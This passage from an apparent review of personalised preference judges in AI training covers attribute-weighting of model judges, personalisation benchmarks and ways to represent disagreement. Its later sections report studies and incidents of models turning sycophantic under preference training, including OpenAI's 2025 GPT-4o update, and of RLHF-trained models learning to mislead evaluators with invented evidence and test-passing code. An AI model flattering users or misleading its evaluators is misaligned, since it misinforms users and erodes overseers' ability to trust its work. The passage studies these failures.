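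A user's past choices help a judge more than demographics do, but less than a large supply of other people's labels. On Ryan and colleagues' hard PRISM pairs, a scalar reward model given no information about the user scored 63.5%, well above the prompted judge given past choices. The reward model had trained on thousands of pooled labels from the same dataset, while the prompted judge had not. A judge apparently has a lot to learn about what people in general like in such answers before individual taste becomes the main difficulty.

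Explanations of past verdicts helped further, but they took about five times as long to collect as records of clicks and reading times. Those records tended to make predictions worse. He and colleagues also report that their method, averaged over all the models and settings they tried, did not significantly beat always guessing each person's most common verdict. A personal judge would be most valuable when someone disagrees with the majority, but in those cases the method predicted the person's verdict about 36% of the time, barely better than picking one of three verdicts at random.

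PRISM-X shows how easily a developer could miss this failure. GPT-4o's simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the overall popularity of the four models, but they got most individuals' favourites wrong.

Personalised training had a similarly small effect in that experiment. The researchers trained one small Llama model on everyone's PRISM ratings (the pooled model) and another that also learned a short numerical code for each participant (the personalised model). Participants chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5% and the original model's 22.0%, so most of the gain over the original model came from learning what people liked in general. They chose the first answer from a model given a written profile only 17.7% of the time, partly because its answers were shorter.

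### Answers that only look personal

A judge that can't predict a person's choices may still reward signs of personal attention. In *APM* (2026), researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user, and a judge's score for personalisation rose by 369%. Giving the judge a user profile reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones. Every model judge gave higher ratings than they did, and the best judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 with theirs. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four judges on personalised research reports. The judges had the same background material as the users, plus six examples, but predicted users' satisfaction no better than someone who always guessed the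 more common verdict. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to mention each user's interests, for example by opening with "Since you love astronomy", while giving everyone the same explanation.

### Measuring a judge's own tastes

A judge with no information about the user still has to weigh brevity against detail. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separate this weighing, which they call prioritisation, from perception, meaning how the judge compares two answers on each quality. They had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and humour. They then estimated how much each attribute counted towards a judge's overall choice:

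P(judge picks A) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b is the judge's general leaning towards A or B. In the Moon example, d is +1 if the short answer has more of an attribute and −1 if the long answer does, and b is zero. Two judges may agree that the short answer is briefer and the long one more hands-on. If the first gives brevity a weight of 0.9 and hands-on detail 0.5, the sum is 0.4 and it picks the short answer 60% of the time. If the second uses weights of 0.2 and 1.0, the sum is −0.8 and it picks the short answer 31% of the time.

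Real judges show this pattern. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. That figure leaves out comparisons on which either judge was undecided or changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so it probably overstates how often they agree. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy, at 64.2%, so some of their disagreements must be mistakes rather than differences of taste. The estimated weights differed between judges but were stable for each one. One Gemma model, for instance, weighted empathy above correctness.

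Developers can use the same formula to steer a judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels in a target dataset. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The researchers also compared this method with fine-tuning on four judges. The new weights did better on all four with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three when it used all the labels. Comparing a pair of responses on 87 attributes, in both orders, takes 174 model calls, but using 12 attributes gave nearly the same accuracy.

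The method shows how much weight a judge gives each criterion, so a developer can notice when correctness gets too little and increase it. But the target labels were mostly pooled, so the experiment shows how to match a dataset's standards. It leaves open whether the method could match one user's standards, and few users would supply 256 labels.

### Representing disagreement

The simplest way to serve both kinds of user is to keep one judge and give it each user's own criteria, such as "short answers, no activities". This requires no extra training, and there is good evidence that judges can apply such criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,830 pairs in which both answers were sound but only one met a particular user's criteria. Without information about the user, the best judge scored 72% to 76%, depending on the topic, while accuracy was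 nearly perfect with the true criteria. That last result is inflated, because a model wrote the answers to meet or miss those same criteria, and the users themselves did not choose between them.

Finding out a user's criteria is the difficult part. In Ma and colleagues' tests, judges became less accurate when given a user's past questions, but their accuracy recovered when another model first turned the history into a list of criteria. Users can also write their own criteria, and these seem to last. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants said that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. However, in the original PRISM study, the values people stated only weakly matched the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Collecting the information covertly saves users the effort, but participants found methods that infer preferences much less acceptable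 than methods that ask for them (52.5 against 74.2 out of 100).

A developer could instead train a separate judge for each group of users. A minority's labels would then count fully within its own judge, but each judge would have less data. Ten groups sharing 10,000 labels equally would have 1,000 each, and reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The developer must also decide how to define the groups. Demographic groups contain both people who want short answers and people who want long ones, so ten judges might still fail a large share of users.

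Some methods use fewer resources by learning the groups from the labels, or by sharing most of one model and adding a small set of numbers for each user. On Ryan and colleagues' hard PRISM pairs, three such methods scored between 54% and 58%, lower than the pooled reward model, which had more training data. A new user has no labels at first, so these methods have to start from the general pattern.

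A third option is a judge that predicts the distribution of verdicts, here 60% for the short answer and 40% for the long one. A policy could respond by giving the short answer and offering the activity, or by asking which the parent wants. To estimate one split to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs labels from about 100 people, though a model that learns from similar requests can need fewer labels per request. The prediction doesn't identify which answer this parent prefers. Training also still needs a rule for turning a 60–40 split into reward, and rewarding the majority's choice would bring back the original problem.

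### When people prefer the wrong answer

Even a perfect prediction of what one user will choose may be a bad target. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human raters and reward models sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. A personalised judge is especially likely to miss this sycophancy, because agreeing with the parent who believes the shadow story is, in a sense, giving that parent what they want.

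Training on preferences made models more sycophantic in PRISM-X. Another model scored answers for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the trained models scored about half a point higher than the untrained ones. Among answers of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a user rating 2.3 points higher out of 100. Specific, tailored content went with a larger increase, 4.9 points, so people were mostly rewarding something useful. A policy that learns from their ratings will become more sycophantic as well as more specific.

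In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

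The model did well on automatic tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company's explanation is an early assessment and gives no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

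People can also approve a wrong answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned bonuses for judging correctly. They approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, depending on the task and reward, but the work was hardly more correct.

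After training, the models misled evaluators more often. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one of the reward models. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. The question-answering models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming models wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try, although nobody had trained the models to deceive. A judge that matched these evaluators perfectly would have rewarded the same tricks. The models were small and the time limits tight, so current systems and more careful raters might give different figures.

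### Who chooses the principles

One reply is to judge answers by written principles, as Constitutional AI did, instead of by what people like. A principle such as "correct the user's false beliefs politely" would favour the true account of the Moon even if the parent preferred the shadow story. But principles only help if they are built into the reward and the tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

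Another reply is to ask people again later. The parent might enjoy the shadow story at bedtime and regret it when a teacher corrects the child. Later ratings could capture that regret, but they would arrive slowly, many users would never give one, and some would never discover the mistake. More time to think may not be enough either, since the reward model behind the rise from 41% to 65% was trained on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit.

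The objection to written principles is that someone must choose them. A company that writes its own can impose its staff's values on users in 75 countries, and the PRISM simulations suggest that a narrow panel would serve people outside it badly. Kirk and colleagues point to assemblies where members of the public deliberate, but note that people may reach different conclusions as a group than they would individually. Even when people agree on the principles, they still have to decide which takes priority. For example, "be honest" and "be encouraging" conflict when a user shares a weak business plan. Cao and colleagues observe that improving a judge's perception doesn't determine whose standards it should follow.

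This objection applies to pooled preferences too. Developers choose the raters, write their instructions and decide how to combine their labels, and these choices are harder for outsiders to inspect than a published list of principles. A developer can also limit what the principles cover, leaving length and tone to the user but not factual matters such as the cause of the Moon's phases. Feedback on the business plan falls between the two, because the user may sincerely want encouragement and still be worse off for getting it.
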